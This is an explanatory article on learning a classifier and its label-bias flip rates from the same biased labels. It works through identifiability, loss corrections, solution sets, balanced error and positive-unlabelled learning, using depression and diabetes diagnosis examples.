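# Learning a classifier and its label bias from the same biased labels: identifiability and positive-unlabelled learning

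## True labels, biased labels and flip rates

A classifier is a model that takes a description of an item, its features, and returns a probability for each class the item might belong to. In most applications it learns from examples that people have labelled. Label bias is error in those labels that leans in one direction, and a classifier that fits biased labels well will reproduce the bias. One remedy keeps the labels as they are and places a small bias model between the classifier's prediction and the recorded label. The bias model consists of a few probabilities that describe how often a label of one kind turns into the other. This works when those probabilities are known. Often they aren't, and one can try to learn them together with the classifier from the biased labels alone, but many different combinations of classifier and bias model can fit such labels equally well. Statisticians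 and economists call this an identification problem. It also arises in positive-unlabelled learning, where only some members of one class are labelled.

General practitioners' diagnoses of depression are an everyday example of biased labels. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009), a meta-analysis in the *Lancet*, compared doctors' unassisted diagnoses with the results of structured or semi-structured interviews. In the 19 studies that measured both kinds of error, doctors diagnosed depression in 50.1% of the patients who had it and in 18.7% of those who did not. If 21.9% of patients are depressed, doctors make about 15 false diagnoses and 10 correct ones per 100 patients, and miss 10 cases. A screening model trained on these diagnoses would therefore be trained on labels that are wrong about a quarter of the time.

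### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning | In the depression case |
|---|---|---|
| y | true label, 1 or 0; absent from the training data | whether the interview finds depression |
| ỹ | biased label, the one on record | whether the doctor diagnoses depression |
| η(x) | class posterior: probability that y = 1 given features x | chance that a patient like this is depressed |
| q(x) | label posterior: probability that ỹ = 1 given features x | chance that a patient like this gets the diagnosis |
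| a | probability of a recorded 1 when the true label is 0 | 0.187 |
| b | probability of a recorded 1 when the true label is 1 | 0.501 |

The flip rates are a and b, although b is the probability that a true 1 stays a 1. A true 1 flips with probability 1 − b, and many papers use 1 − b instead of b. Perfect labels have a = 0 and b = 1.

Flip rates are specific to the record that the labels come from, rather than to a disease or a profession. The same meta-analysis found that doctors wrote depression in their notes in only 33.6% of true cases, so labels taken from the notes would have a much lower b than labels taken from the doctors' stated judgements.

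Flip rates also describe errors in only one direction, from the true label to the recorded one. The share of recorded 1s that are really 0s can be very different. In the depression studies a is 0.187, yet 58% of the diagnoses of depression are wrong, because patients without depression far outnumber patients with it. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, call the reverse description, from the recorded label to the true one, a contamination model. They prefer it for their own problem, telling neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, where even a careful sample of one particle contains some of the other. Converting between the two descriptions with Bayes' rule requires the share of the population whose true label is 1.

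### The observation equation

A patient with features x can receive a diagnosis by being depressed and having a doctor who notices, or by not being depressed and having a doctor who diagnoses it anyway. Those routes have probabilities b·η(x) and a·(1 − η(x)). Their sum is the probability of a diagnosis:

q(x) = b·η(x) + a·(1 − η(x)) = a + (b − a)·η(x)

Most of what follows relies on this observation equation. With enough patients of each kind, we can estimate the left-hand side from the biased labels by counting how many have the diagnosis, but we observe none of the quantities on the right-hand side.

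The equation uses the same a and b for every x, so it assumes that, given the true label, the errors do not depend on the features. Errors of this kind are called class-conditional noise. The features may still be related to the recorded label, but only through the true one. The assumption fails if, for example, doctors miss depression more often in men than in women and sex is among the features. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general form of the equation in which the flip rates may depend on x.

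The equation makes q a linear function of η. It equals a when the true label is certainly 0 and b when it is certainly 1. If a = b, q is the same for every η, and the recorded label carries no information about the true one, as Menon and colleagues point out. They therefore assume a < b throughout, which in their notation means that the two error probabilities sum to less than one. A higher η then always means a higher q, so a classifier trained naively on the biased labels still ranks patients in the right order.

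With the doctors' flip rates, q(x) never rises above 0.501, however ill the patient. Even if a classifier matches q(x) exactly, flagging patients who score above 0.5 will therefore pick out only those whose chance of depression exceeds about 99.7%, which in practice is almost nobody. An even chance of depression corresponds to a score of 0.344, halfway between a and b.

### Correcting the bias when the flip rates are known

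If a and b are known and differ, the observation equation can simply run backwards:

η(x) = (q(x) − a) / (b − a)

So one trains an ordinary classifier on the biased labels, reads its output as an estimate of q(x), and rescales it. A patient with a 30% chance of a diagnosis has a (0.30 − 0.187)/0.314, or 36%, chance of depression. Rescaling multiplies any error in the estimate of q by 1/(b − a), here a little over three. It also gives a negative probability when the estimate is below a. An estimated q of 0.15, for example, becomes a −12% probability of depression.

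The alternative is to use the flip rates during training. Let f(x) be the classifier's output, now meant as an estimate of η(x). The loss, the number that training minimizes, then compares the recorded label with a + (b − a)·f(x), the implied probability of a recorded 1, instead of with f(x) itself. Suppose the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of depression and the record shows no diagnosis. The implied chance of a diagnosis is 0.438, so the usual logarithmic loss is −log(0.562), or 0.58. Without the correction, it would be −log(0.2), or 1.61. The correction reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the record because doctors so often miss real cases. After training, f(x) is the prediction, and the flip rates are no longer needed.

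Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this forward correction. They prove that, for the logarithmic loss and others like it, the same function minimises the corrected loss on biased labels and the ordinary loss on true labels. The theorem assumes that the flip rates are correct, that a ≠ b, and that the network is flexible enough to represent that function.

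Their backward correction changes the loss itself, not the prediction. Write ℓ₁ for the loss the prediction would incur if the label were 1, and ℓ₀ for the loss if it were 0. The corrected loss is

- for a recorded 1: [(1 − a)·ℓ₁ − (1 − b)·ℓ₀] / (b − a)
- for a recorded 0: [b·ℓ₀ − a·ℓ₁] / (b − a)

Averaged over the random flips, these exactly equal the loss on the true label. This property is stronger than the forward method's because it holds for every classifier, not only the best one. But with the doctors' rates, a recorded 1 counts as 2.59·ℓ₁ − 1.59·ℓ₀, which can be negative, and the weights grow without limit as a and b approach each other. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments on image and text data sets, forward correction did better than backward. Errors in the estimated flip rates kept both from near-perfect results.

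The same construction appears in work on fairness. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, consider decisions such as mortgage approvals, where the recorded decisions may be biased against one group. Their classifier predicts the unbiased decision, and a linear layer with the same form as the observation equation converts this into a prediction of the recorded decision. Each group has its own pair of rates. If lenders refuse 30% of the applicants from a disadvantaged group who ought to be approved, and never approve one who ought to be refused, then a = 0 and b = 0.7 for that group. Kehrenberg and colleagues set the rates using a target for the share of each group that would be approved if there were no bias. They state explicitly that this target cannot be obtained from the training data.

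### Flips in one direction only

Many records contain errors of only one kind. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. Someone with no diabetes diagnosis may not have diabetes, or may have it undiagnosed. Data in which some positives are labelled and everything else is unlabelled are called positive-unlabelled (PU) data.

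In the present notation, PU data are the case a = 0. No true negative ever gets a label, and the observation equation shrinks to

q(x) = b·η(x)

Here b is the share of true positives that carry a label. Papers on PU learning call this share the label frequency, written c, and call the assumption that it is constant "selected completely at random", or SCAR. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) treats PU data and two-sided label noise in one framework, and Blanchard and colleagues also describe PU learning as label noise on only one side.

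Diabetes diagnoses in the United States provide a numerical example. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports a national survey that asked adults whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes, and also tested their blood. Between August 2021 and August 2023, 11.3% of adults had diagnosed diabetes and another 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, 15.8% in total. So b is 11.3/15.8, or about 0.72. The survey counts everyone who reports a diagnosis as a real case, so a = 0 by construction. About one in twenty adults with no diagnosis has the disease. CDC's *A U.S. Report Card* (2026) still reports that more than one in four adults with diabetes do not know they have it.

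The survey also suggests that the flip rate varies with age. Dividing diagnosed by total diabetes within each age group gives a b of about 0.61 for adults aged 20 to 39, 0.68 for those aged 40 to 59, and 0.75 for those aged 60 and over. A single b of 0.72 is therefore an approximation for a classifier that uses age as a feature, and it is least accurate for the youngest group.

Without the blood tests, someone with only the medical records would see that 11.3% of adults had a diagnosis, but would have no direct way to tell a common disease that doctors often miss from a rarer one that they nearly always catch. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the label frequency as not identifiable for this reason.

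### Identification and estimation

A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the observed data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the concept in economics, Lewbel (2018) asks informally whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population that the data come from. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the observed data exactly the same distribution. If two such models have different values of a parameter, that parameter is not identifiable.

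Whether something is identifiable depends on what we assume. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, use squaring to illustrate the underlying mathematics. If we know from the data only that the square of a number is 4, the number could be 2 or −2, and we could not tell which, however much more data we had. If we also assume that the number is not negative, we can conclude from the same data that it is 2.

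Data with biased labels determine the distribution of x and the function q(x), leaving a, b and η(x) unknown. If a and b are known and differ, the rescaling formula gives exactly one η for each q, so η is identifiable.

Identification is separate from estimation, which concerns how close one can get to a parameter's true value with the sample at hand. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on keeping the two apart, and Basse and Bojinov express the distinction as "what" one can learn from data versus "how". An identifiable parameter can still be hopeless to estimate in practice. If a = 0.50 and b = 0.51, and both are known, η is identifiable, but an error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of 100 points in η. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of models of decision-making, likewise notes that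 a parameter that is identifiable in principle need not be precisely estimable at realistic sample sizes.

More data of the same kind will reduce an estimation error. But if the parameter is not identifiable, more data will only determine more precisely a set of answers that the learner cannot choose between. As Lewbel notes, no estimator can then be consistent, that is, certain to approach the true value as the sample grows.

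### Learning everything from the biased labels

Patrini and colleagues say that the flip rates are unknown in most applications. In the forward correction, the rates are only two extra numbers in a formula that training already differentiates, so training could adjust them along with the classifier until the predicted labels match the recorded ones. Neural networks with a learnable layer of this kind exist. Patrini and colleagues report that training an earlier one appeared problematic and needed additional heuristics, and they chose to estimate the flip rates separately.

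An example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) suggests that changing the training procedure may not remove the difficulty. Take an item whose recorded label is 1 with probability 0.7. It may be certainly positive, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, or it may be positive with probability 0.7, with a = 0.233 and b = 0.9. Both accounts predict the same recorded labels, but they differ in the probability that the item is positive and in the labellers' error rates.

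That is only one item, but a data set contains many values of x, and the observation equation assumes they all share the same a and b. This sharing might give the learner far more information. The question is whether it is enough to determine the flip rates and the classifier together and, if not, what else the learner would need to know.

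## Why many pairs of flip rates and classifiers fit equally well

Sharing the flip rates across all inputs narrows the possibilities. Taken alone, the item in the example from Liu and colleagues could have any probability of being positive, from 0 to 1. Suppose a second item gets a recorded 1 with probability 0.25. This rules out the account with a = 0.3, under which even a certain negative would get a recorded 1 more often. The account with a = 0.233 survives, as do a = 0.1 with b = 0.8 and a = 0 with b = 1. A further item eliminates a pair only if it gets a recorded 1 less often or more often than that pair allows. A whole region of pairs remains unless the labels are free of bias.

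### The solution set

Suppose we know q(x) exactly for every x, as we would with unlimited biased labels. We want every combination of flip rates a′ and b′ and classifier η′ that could have produced it. The primes distinguish these candidates from the true a, b and η. Assume for now that b′ > a′. A candidate must satisfy the observation equation:

q(x) = a′ + (b′ − a′)·η′(x)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of a′ and b′, so it always lies between them. Hence a′ cannot exceed the smallest value of q, and b′ cannot be below the largest. There are no other restrictions. Take any a′ from 0 to min q and any b′ from max q to 1, and set

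η′(x) = (q(x) − a′) / (b′ − a′)

The numerator is never negative and never larger than the denominator, so η′(x) is a proper probability. Putting it back into the observation equation returns q(x) exactly. The solutions therefore fill a rectangle,

0 ≤ a′ ≤ min q and max q ≤ b′ ≤ 1,

with one classifier for each point. (If q approaches a lowest or highest value without reaching it, that limit takes the place of the minimum or maximum.)

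The true pair is in the rectangle because q lies between a and b. The pair a′ = 0, b′ = 1 is also in the rectangle. Under this pair, every label is correct and η′ equals q. Within this model, we therefore cannot tell from biased labels alone that they are biased, however many we have. Blanchard and colleagues call the equivalent solution in their own model trivial, and it is always available.

Biased labels can still give an upper bound on the bias. The false-positive rate a is at most min q, and the rate of missed positives, 1 − b, is at most 1 − max q. If doctors diagnose depression in only 5% of some group of patients, and their false-positive rate is the same for all patients, then they diagnose it in at most 5% of healthy patients.

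The rectangle shrinks to a single point only if min q = 0 and max q = 1. Since q always lies between a and b, this requires a = 0 and b = 1, which means the labels are unbiased. If we know that a = 0, as in positive-unlabelled data, only the edge a′ = 0 remains, and b′ can still be anything from max q to 1.

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, reach the same conclusion by replacing the true distribution of features among positives with a blend that includes a small share of the negatives' distribution. A suitable change in the noise rates then leaves the observed distributions unchanged. Unless we assume something about how features are distributed in each class, we have no grounds for preferring the true distribution to the blend.

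### Exchanging the classes

Dropping the assumption that b′ > a′ adds a second set of solutions, the mirror images of the first. Take any solution and swap the meanings of 0 and 1 in the true label, so that

a″ = b′, b″ = a′ and η″ = 1 − η′

The observation equation gives b′ + (a′ − b′)(1 − η′), which simplifies to a′ + (b′ − a′)η′, and this equals q. In the depression case, a true label of 1 would mean that the patient is not depressed, with a″ = 0.501 and b″ = 0.187. A learner with no other information could settle on this version, and anyone who read its output as the probability of depression would actually be reading the probability that the patient is not depressed.

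Requiring b > a rules out the mirror solutions. This is a mild assumption, since it means only that positives get a recorded 1 more often than negatives do. But each mirror solution has exactly one partner in the rectangle, so the whole rectangle remains. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, likewise remark that fixing the orientation of the labels does not make up for the missing information. Liu and colleagues allow for the swap in their definition of identifiability, which requires a unique answer only up to a relabelling of the classes.

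### A worked example

Suppose the features divide a population into four cells of equal size, whose members have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of being positive. The true flip rates are a = 0.1 and b = 0.7. The observation equation then gives q = 0.16, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.64, and enough biased labels determine these four numbers and nothing else. So a′ can be anything from 0 to 0.16 and b′ anything from 0.64 to 1. The table shows the true pair, in the second row, and the four corners of the rectangle. Prevalence is the share of positives in the population, and the last column lists the cells whose η′ is above 0.5.

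| a′ | b′ | η′, cell 1 | η′, cell 2 | η′, cell 3 | η′, cell 4 | Prevalence | Cells classified as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.385 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.469 | 3 and 4 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.719 | 1 | 0.602 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.571 | 0.268 | 4 |

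All five rows predict the same recorded labels in every cell. They differ in the share of the population that is positive, which ranges from a quarter to well over half, and in how they classify the third cell. Someone who took the labels at face value would classify that cell as 0 and have a true error rate of 27.5%, compared with 22.5% for the best possible rule.

Raising either a′ or b′ lowers η′ in every cell, so the extremes are always at two corners of the rectangle. For any x, η′(x) is lowest at (min q, 1) and highest at (0, max q), which gives the range

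(q(x) − min q) / (1 − min q) ≤ η′(x) ≤ q(x) / max q

Mondal and Wang (2024) derive these limits in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, for survey answers that respondents may misreport. They rely on a feature that affects the true answer but not misreporting, such as randomly assigned eligibility for a job training programme. They prove that the limits are sharp, meaning that the data and the assumptions allow no narrower ones. In the example, the third cell's probability could be anything from 0.36 to 0.72. But each choice of a′ and b′ fixes the probabilities of all four cells, so the third cell cannot be at the top of its range while the second is at the bottom.

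Averaging over the population puts prevalence between (mean q − min q)/(1 − min q) and mean q/max q, here 0.27 and 0.60. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, argue that analysts should report such ranges, based on assumptions they can justify, instead of adding dubious assumptions to get a single number. They compute the ranges by linear programming for a variety of error models. They also note that without any assumptions about the errors, noisy labels carry no information about the true ones. The range of 0.27 to 0.60 therefore depends on the assumption that all four cells share the same flip rates.

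Better features would narrow the range but not eliminate it. Suppose the population also contained two very rare cells, one with only negatives and one with only positives. They would add q = 0.1 and q = 0.7 to the data and shrink the rectangle to a′ ≤ 0.1 and b′ ≥ 0.7. The prevalence could still be anywhere between about 0.32 and 0.55. Because q always lies between a and b, no set of features could make the rectangle any smaller with these flip rates.

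The solutions also differ in how many of the labels are wrong. Across the rectangle, between 0% and 30% of the recorded 1s are really 0s (the truth is 14%), and between 0% and 35% of the recorded 0s are really 1s (the truth is 23%). Blanchard and colleagues prove that the possible pairs of percentages fill a four-sided region, with the trivial solution at one corner. The opposite corner, here a′ = 0.16 and b′ = 0.64, has the largest sum of the two percentages and is the only solution that satisfies irreducibility, the condition that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing some of the other's.

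### Why training cannot choose

A learner that fits the flip rates and the classifier together minimises a loss on the recorded labels, and every solution attains the same minimum. Let r(x) = a′ + (b′ − a′)·f(x) be the probability of a recorded 1 that a candidate implies. At a given x the recorded label is 1 with probability q, so the expected logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, is

−q·log r − (1 − q)·log(1 − r)

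Adding and subtracting the same terms in q splits it into two parts:

[q·log(q/r) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − r))] + [−q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q)]

The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and r, which is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. The second is the entropy of the recorded label, which training cannot change because it depends only on the data. The loss is therefore lowest when r equals q everywhere, and this condition defines the solution set.

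In the four-cell example, every row of the table has an expected loss of 0.594, using natural logarithms. The true classifier, with η = 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, has a loss of 0.669 when combined with the flip rates 0 and 1. With these flip rates, it therefore does worse on the biased labels than four wrong classifiers whose flip rates compensate for their errors.

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, give the same decomposition for any number of classes. They also explain the ambiguity by splitting the true flips into two rounds, one after the other. The classifier can absorb the first round, so that it predicts a partly corrupted label, while the bias model accounts for the second. In the example, a classifier that has absorbed flips with rates 0.0625 and 0.8125 needs a bias model with rates 0.05 and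 0.85 to reproduce the true rates of 0.1 and 0.7. At one extreme, shown in the first row of the table, the classifier absorbs all the flips and predicts the recorded label.

The table also contains solutions that err in the other direction. With a′ = 0.16 and b′ = 0.64, the bias model overestimates the flipping and the classifier is overconfident. It gives the first cell no chance of being positive and the fourth cell no chance of being negative, when the true probability is 10% in both cases. Such solutions are possible because no cell in the example is certain to be of one class.

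Holding back some of the biased labels for validation doesn't help, since the solutions fit those labels equally well too. Replacing the logarithmic loss doesn't help either, because all the solutions have the same r, so any loss that compares the recorded label with r has the same value for each of them. With a finite sample, the best-fitting q will differ a little from the true one, but many combinations of flip rates and classifier will still produce it. A regulariser, an extra term in the loss that favours some kinds of solution over others, can break the tie, but the choice of which kinds to favour comes from its designer, not from the labels.

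### What all the solutions have in common

Every η′ is q shifted and rescaled, and the scale factor is positive because b′ > a′. All the solutions therefore put the inputs in the same order, from least to most likely to be positive. They also agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between these probabilities. In every row of the table, the step from the second cell to the third is one and a half times the step from the first to the second. However, the biased labels don't determine the probabilities themselves.

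This depends on a and b being the same for every input. If they differ between groups, the order is reliable only within each group.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of truly positive inputs that a classifier flags against the share of truly negative inputs that it flags, as the threshold for flagging falls. The curve depends only on the order in which the classifier flags inputs. Every solution flags them in the same order, so all solutions have the same curve when measured against the true labels. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best possible tests built from the biased data likewise trace the same curve as those built from clean data.

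However, we cannot plot that curve from the biased labels alone. Its usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. In the four-cell example, the ranking has an AUC of 0.71 against the biased labels and 0.84 against the true labels, and other solutions imply values up to 0.92. When Blanchard and colleagues used estimated error rates to correct the measured curve for their neutron detector, the classifier turned out to be much more accurate than the uncorrected curve suggested, because many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels.

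### Balanced error

Choosing the threshold that minimises balanced error also works despite the label bias. Balanced error is the average of the share of positives that a classifier misses and the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. If the classifier flags a share t of the true positives and a share u of the true negatives, its balanced error is (1 − (t − u))/2, so minimising it means maximising t − u.

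Now measure the same thing on the biased labels. Let s₁ be the share of recorded 1s that are really 0s, and s₀ the share of recorded 0s that are really 1s. The classifier flags (1 − s₁)·t + s₁·u of the recorded 1s and (1 − s₀)·u + s₀·t of the recorded 0s. The difference between these is

(1 − s₀ − s₁)·(t − u)

The factor in front is the same for every classifier and is positive whenever a < b. In the example it is 0.63. The bias moves every classifier's balanced error closer to that of random guessing, but the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the biased labels still has the lowest on the true ones. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* proves this and shows the same for AUC.

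The best classifier by this measure flags an input when its probability of being positive exceeds the prevalence. This is the same as flagging it when q(x) exceeds the overall share of recorded 1s, which can be counted from the biased labels. That share is 0.385 in the example, so the rule flags the third and fourth cells, whichever solution is true. For the depression diagnoses, where 21.9% of patients are depressed, the rule would flag patients whose chance of being diagnosed exceeds 25.6%.

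Ordinary accuracy lacks this property and can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. For example, a rule that flags only the fourth cell is more accurate on the biased labels than a rule that flags the third and fourth (68.5% against 66.5%), but less accurate on the true labels (72.5% against 77.5%). The rule that flags both cells has the lower balanced error on both sets of labels.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* also proves that, among measures that depend on the two error rates and the prevalence, balanced error is the only one for which the share of recorded 1s determines the best threshold whatever the corruption. Particular kinds of corruption allow exceptions. For example, if positives and negatives flip with equal probability, so that a = 1 − b, the threshold that maximises accuracy stays at 0.5, and we do not need to know the flip probability.

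The same paper tests the result by flipping labels at random in standard data sets, training on the flipped labels and measuring balanced error on clean ones. With 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, the error rose only from 3.6% to 4.1% on handwritten digits, and from 6.9% to 10.5% on spam emails. That increase is estimation error, which training on a larger number of biased labels would reduce. It arises because the bias leaves less signal in each label, and the paper's theoretical bound on it grows as s₀ + s₁ approaches 1.

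### Which uses need the flip rates

A clinic that can offer follow-up appointments to 50 patients can choose those with the highest scores without knowing a or b, because the same 50 people have the highest scores under every solution. A developer choosing between two models by AUC or balanced error doesn't need to know a or b either, and can use the biased labels as they are.

The clinic does need the flip rates if it wants to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should offer an appointment to anyone whose chance of depression exceeds 0.2. In general, a threshold of τ on η is equivalent to a threshold of a + τ·(b − a) on q. Across the solution set, the threshold on q ranges from τ·max q to min q + τ·(1 − min q). Inputs whose q lies outside that range get the same decision from every solution, and for the rest the decision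 depends on the flip rates.

In the four-cell example, a threshold of 0.5 on η could correspond to a threshold on q anywhere from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the flip rates. Only the third cell lies in that range, so only its classification is uncertain. For a threshold of 0.2 on η, the range is 0.13 to 0.33, and the classifications of the first and second cells are uncertain. The effect of not knowing the flip rates therefore depends on the threshold as well as the data.

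Controlling one kind of error presents the same difficulty. A hospital may want a test that misses at most, say, 20% of malignant tumours. The rule that flags the third and fourth cells misses 29% of positives if a′ = 0 and 13% if a′ = 0.16. The true figure is 21%. The value of b′ doesn't affect this share, because it changes the number of positives in every cell by the same factor. An independent estimate of the false-positive rate alone would therefore be enough to determine the share of positives missed.

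We need both flip rates whenever we treat predicted probabilities as actual probabilities. For example, we need them to check calibration, which means checking whether 80% of the inputs that a model scores at 0.8 are positive. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the true frequency. Hanada and Futami consider a fixed model whose inputs each have a label from one annotator. They prove that a continuum of combinations of flip rates and true frequencies fits such data, and that the calibration error is in general not identifiable either.

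In their example, the scores z are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input with score z gets a recorded 1 with probability 0.35 + 0.3z. If true negatives are recorded as 1 with probability 0.2 and true positives with probability 0.8, the true frequency of positives at score z is 0.25 + 0.5z and the calibration error is 0.125. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the frequency is 0.3125 + 0.375z and the error is 0.156.

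The full solution set for this example extends well beyond those two cases, since a′ can be as high as 0.35 and b′ as low as 0.65. With both at those values, the true frequency is exactly z and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a′ = 0 and b′ = 0.65, its scores are too low by 27 percentage points on average. Adjusting the model to agree with the annotator would replace each score z with 0.35 + 0.3z. If the model was already perfectly calibrated, this would make its calibration worse. In Hanada and Futami's experiments, recalibrating on uncorrected labels sometimes worsened the model's calibration to the true labels.

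## One-sided flips: learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Most work on positive-unlabelled data assumes a = 0 and SCAR. The observation equation is then q(x) = c·η(x), so dividing q(x) by c gives the classifier η(x). The only unknown number needed for this is c, and most of the conditions and methods in this field are meant for finding it.

### Label frequency and class prior

Averaging both sides of the equation over the population gives

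P(labelled) = c·π

We can count the share of items with a label, so knowing either c or π gives the other. In the diabetes example, halving the label frequency from 0.72 to 0.36 would mean doubling the prevalence from 15.8% to 31.6%.

Any c′ from the maximum of q to 1 fits the labels, and these values form the edge a′ = 0 of the rectangle of solutions. If each of the four cells in the earlier example contains 100 people, and half of the positives and none of the negatives are labelled, then q is 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, and 5, 15, 30 and 45 people are labelled. The table shows how many positives each cell contains under different values of c′.

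| c′ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | All 400 people | π′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 95 | 0.24 |
| 0.625 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (true) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 190 | 0.475 |
| 0.45 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 211.1 | 0.53 |

As with two-sided errors, only the third cell's classification is in doubt. Most of its members are positive if c′ is below 0.6 and negative if c′ is above 0.6.

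### One sample or two

The equation P(labelled) = c·π assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from a single sample of the population, but often they are collected separately. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They took 2,453 records from that database and, separately, 4,906 from a general one. The ratio of those two numbers reflects how many records they chose to collect, not how common such proteins are. In this two-sample setting, c has no role and the unknown is π.

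Under the assumptions described below, π can be estimated from either a single sample or two separate samples, but without further assumptions neither setting determines it. Elkan and Noto's statement that one can estimate π only in the single-sample setting is therefore too strong. A single sample does add a lower limit, because π cannot be smaller than the share of items with a label. In the example, two separate samples would allow any π′ up to 0.53, while a single sample allows only values from 0.24 to 0.53.

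Confusing the settings causes errors. In a single sample, removing the labelled items lowers the share of positives among those that remain from π to (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ), or from 0.475 to 0.31 in the example. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this internal label shift and find that algorithms designed for two samples do much worse on single-sample data without a correction for it. Putting the labelled items back among the unlabelled ones restores the population's distribution.

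### A mixture with one unknown part

Under SCAR the labelled positives are a fair sample of all positives. Write P for the distribution of features in the whole population, P₁ for their distribution among positives and P₀ for their distribution among negatives. Then

P = π·P₁ + (1 − π)·P₀

The data determine P and P₁, but not π or P₀. Finding the weight of a known component in a mixture is called mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) lists anomaly detection and crowdsourcing among the other problems where it arises.

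The ambiguity is easy to see in this form. Take some of the positives, a share δ of the population with the same features as positives in general, and count them as negatives instead. The mixture becomes

P = (π − δ)·P₁ + (1 − π + δ)·P₀′, where P₀′ = [δ·P₁ + (1 − π)·P₀] / (1 − π + δ)

P and P₁ are unchanged. Only P₀ has changed, and nobody has a sample of pure negatives to compare it with. In the table, moving a fifth of the positives in this way turns the row for c′ = 0.5 into the row for c′ = 0.625. The four cells lose 2, 6, 12 and 18 positives and gain the same numbers of negatives, so each still contains 100 people.

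The assumed number of positives can't be raised far. If the added positives follow the proportions seen among the labelled people, the fourth cell is the first to run out of negatives, at a total of 211 positives. A total of 240 would put 114 positives in that cell, which has only 100 people.

This limit is the largest share of P₁ that P can contain. Blanchard and colleagues call it the maximal proportion and show that it equals the smallest ratio between the two densities:

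π* = min p(x)/p₁(x)

The minimum is over all x that positives can have. Strictly, it is an infimum, since the ratio may approach its lowest value without reaching it. The proof has two steps. First, if P contains a share π′ of P₁, then p(x) is at least π′·p₁(x) everywhere, so π′ cannot exceed the smallest ratio. Second, if π′ equals the smallest ratio, then p − π′·p₁ is never negative, so dividing it by 1 − π′ gives a proper density that can serve as p₀.

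By Bayes' rule p₁(x) = η(x)·p(x)/π, so the ratio p(x)/p₁(x) is π/η(x) and its smallest value is

π* = π / max η

The corresponding label frequency is c·max η, which equals max q. Choosing the smallest density ratio is therefore the same as choosing the smallest c′ that fits. In the example, max η is 0.9, so this choice gives a prevalence of 0.475/0.9 = 0.53 and a label frequency of 0.45.

### Irreducibility and stronger assumptions

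The maximal proportion equals the true π exactly when max η = 1, which is what irreducibility requires. P₀ is irreducible with respect to P₁ if it cannot be written as γ·P₁ + (1 − γ)·Q for any distribution Q and any γ > 0. This means the negatives must not look like a group with typical positives mixed in. PU learning requires the condition only in this direction, so the positives may contain a component that looks like the negatives.

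Irreducibility requires some inputs to come arbitrarily close to being certain positives, but none has to be certain. Blanchard and colleagues give normal distributions as an example. If positives and negatives have the same variance and different means, η approaches 1 far out on the positives' side, and the condition holds. It fails if the negatives are more spread out, because they then outnumber the positives in both tails. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the standard deviation is 1 for positives and 2 for negatives. The maximal proportion is then 0.63 instead of the true 0.5 if the means are two units apart, but only 0.52 if they are four units apart. Violating the condition may therefore do little harm when the classes are far apart.

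Many estimators need more than irreducibility. The assumptions below run from the strongest to the weakest, and each implies the next.

| Assumption | What it means for η | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Separable classes | 0 or 1 for every item | The average of q over labelled items equals c |
| A region containing only positives | Exactly 1 for some fraction of the positives | The smallest density ratio equals π, and the error can shrink roughly as 1/√n |
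| Irreducibility | Arbitrarily close to 1 | The smallest density ratio equals π, but no rate is guaranteed |

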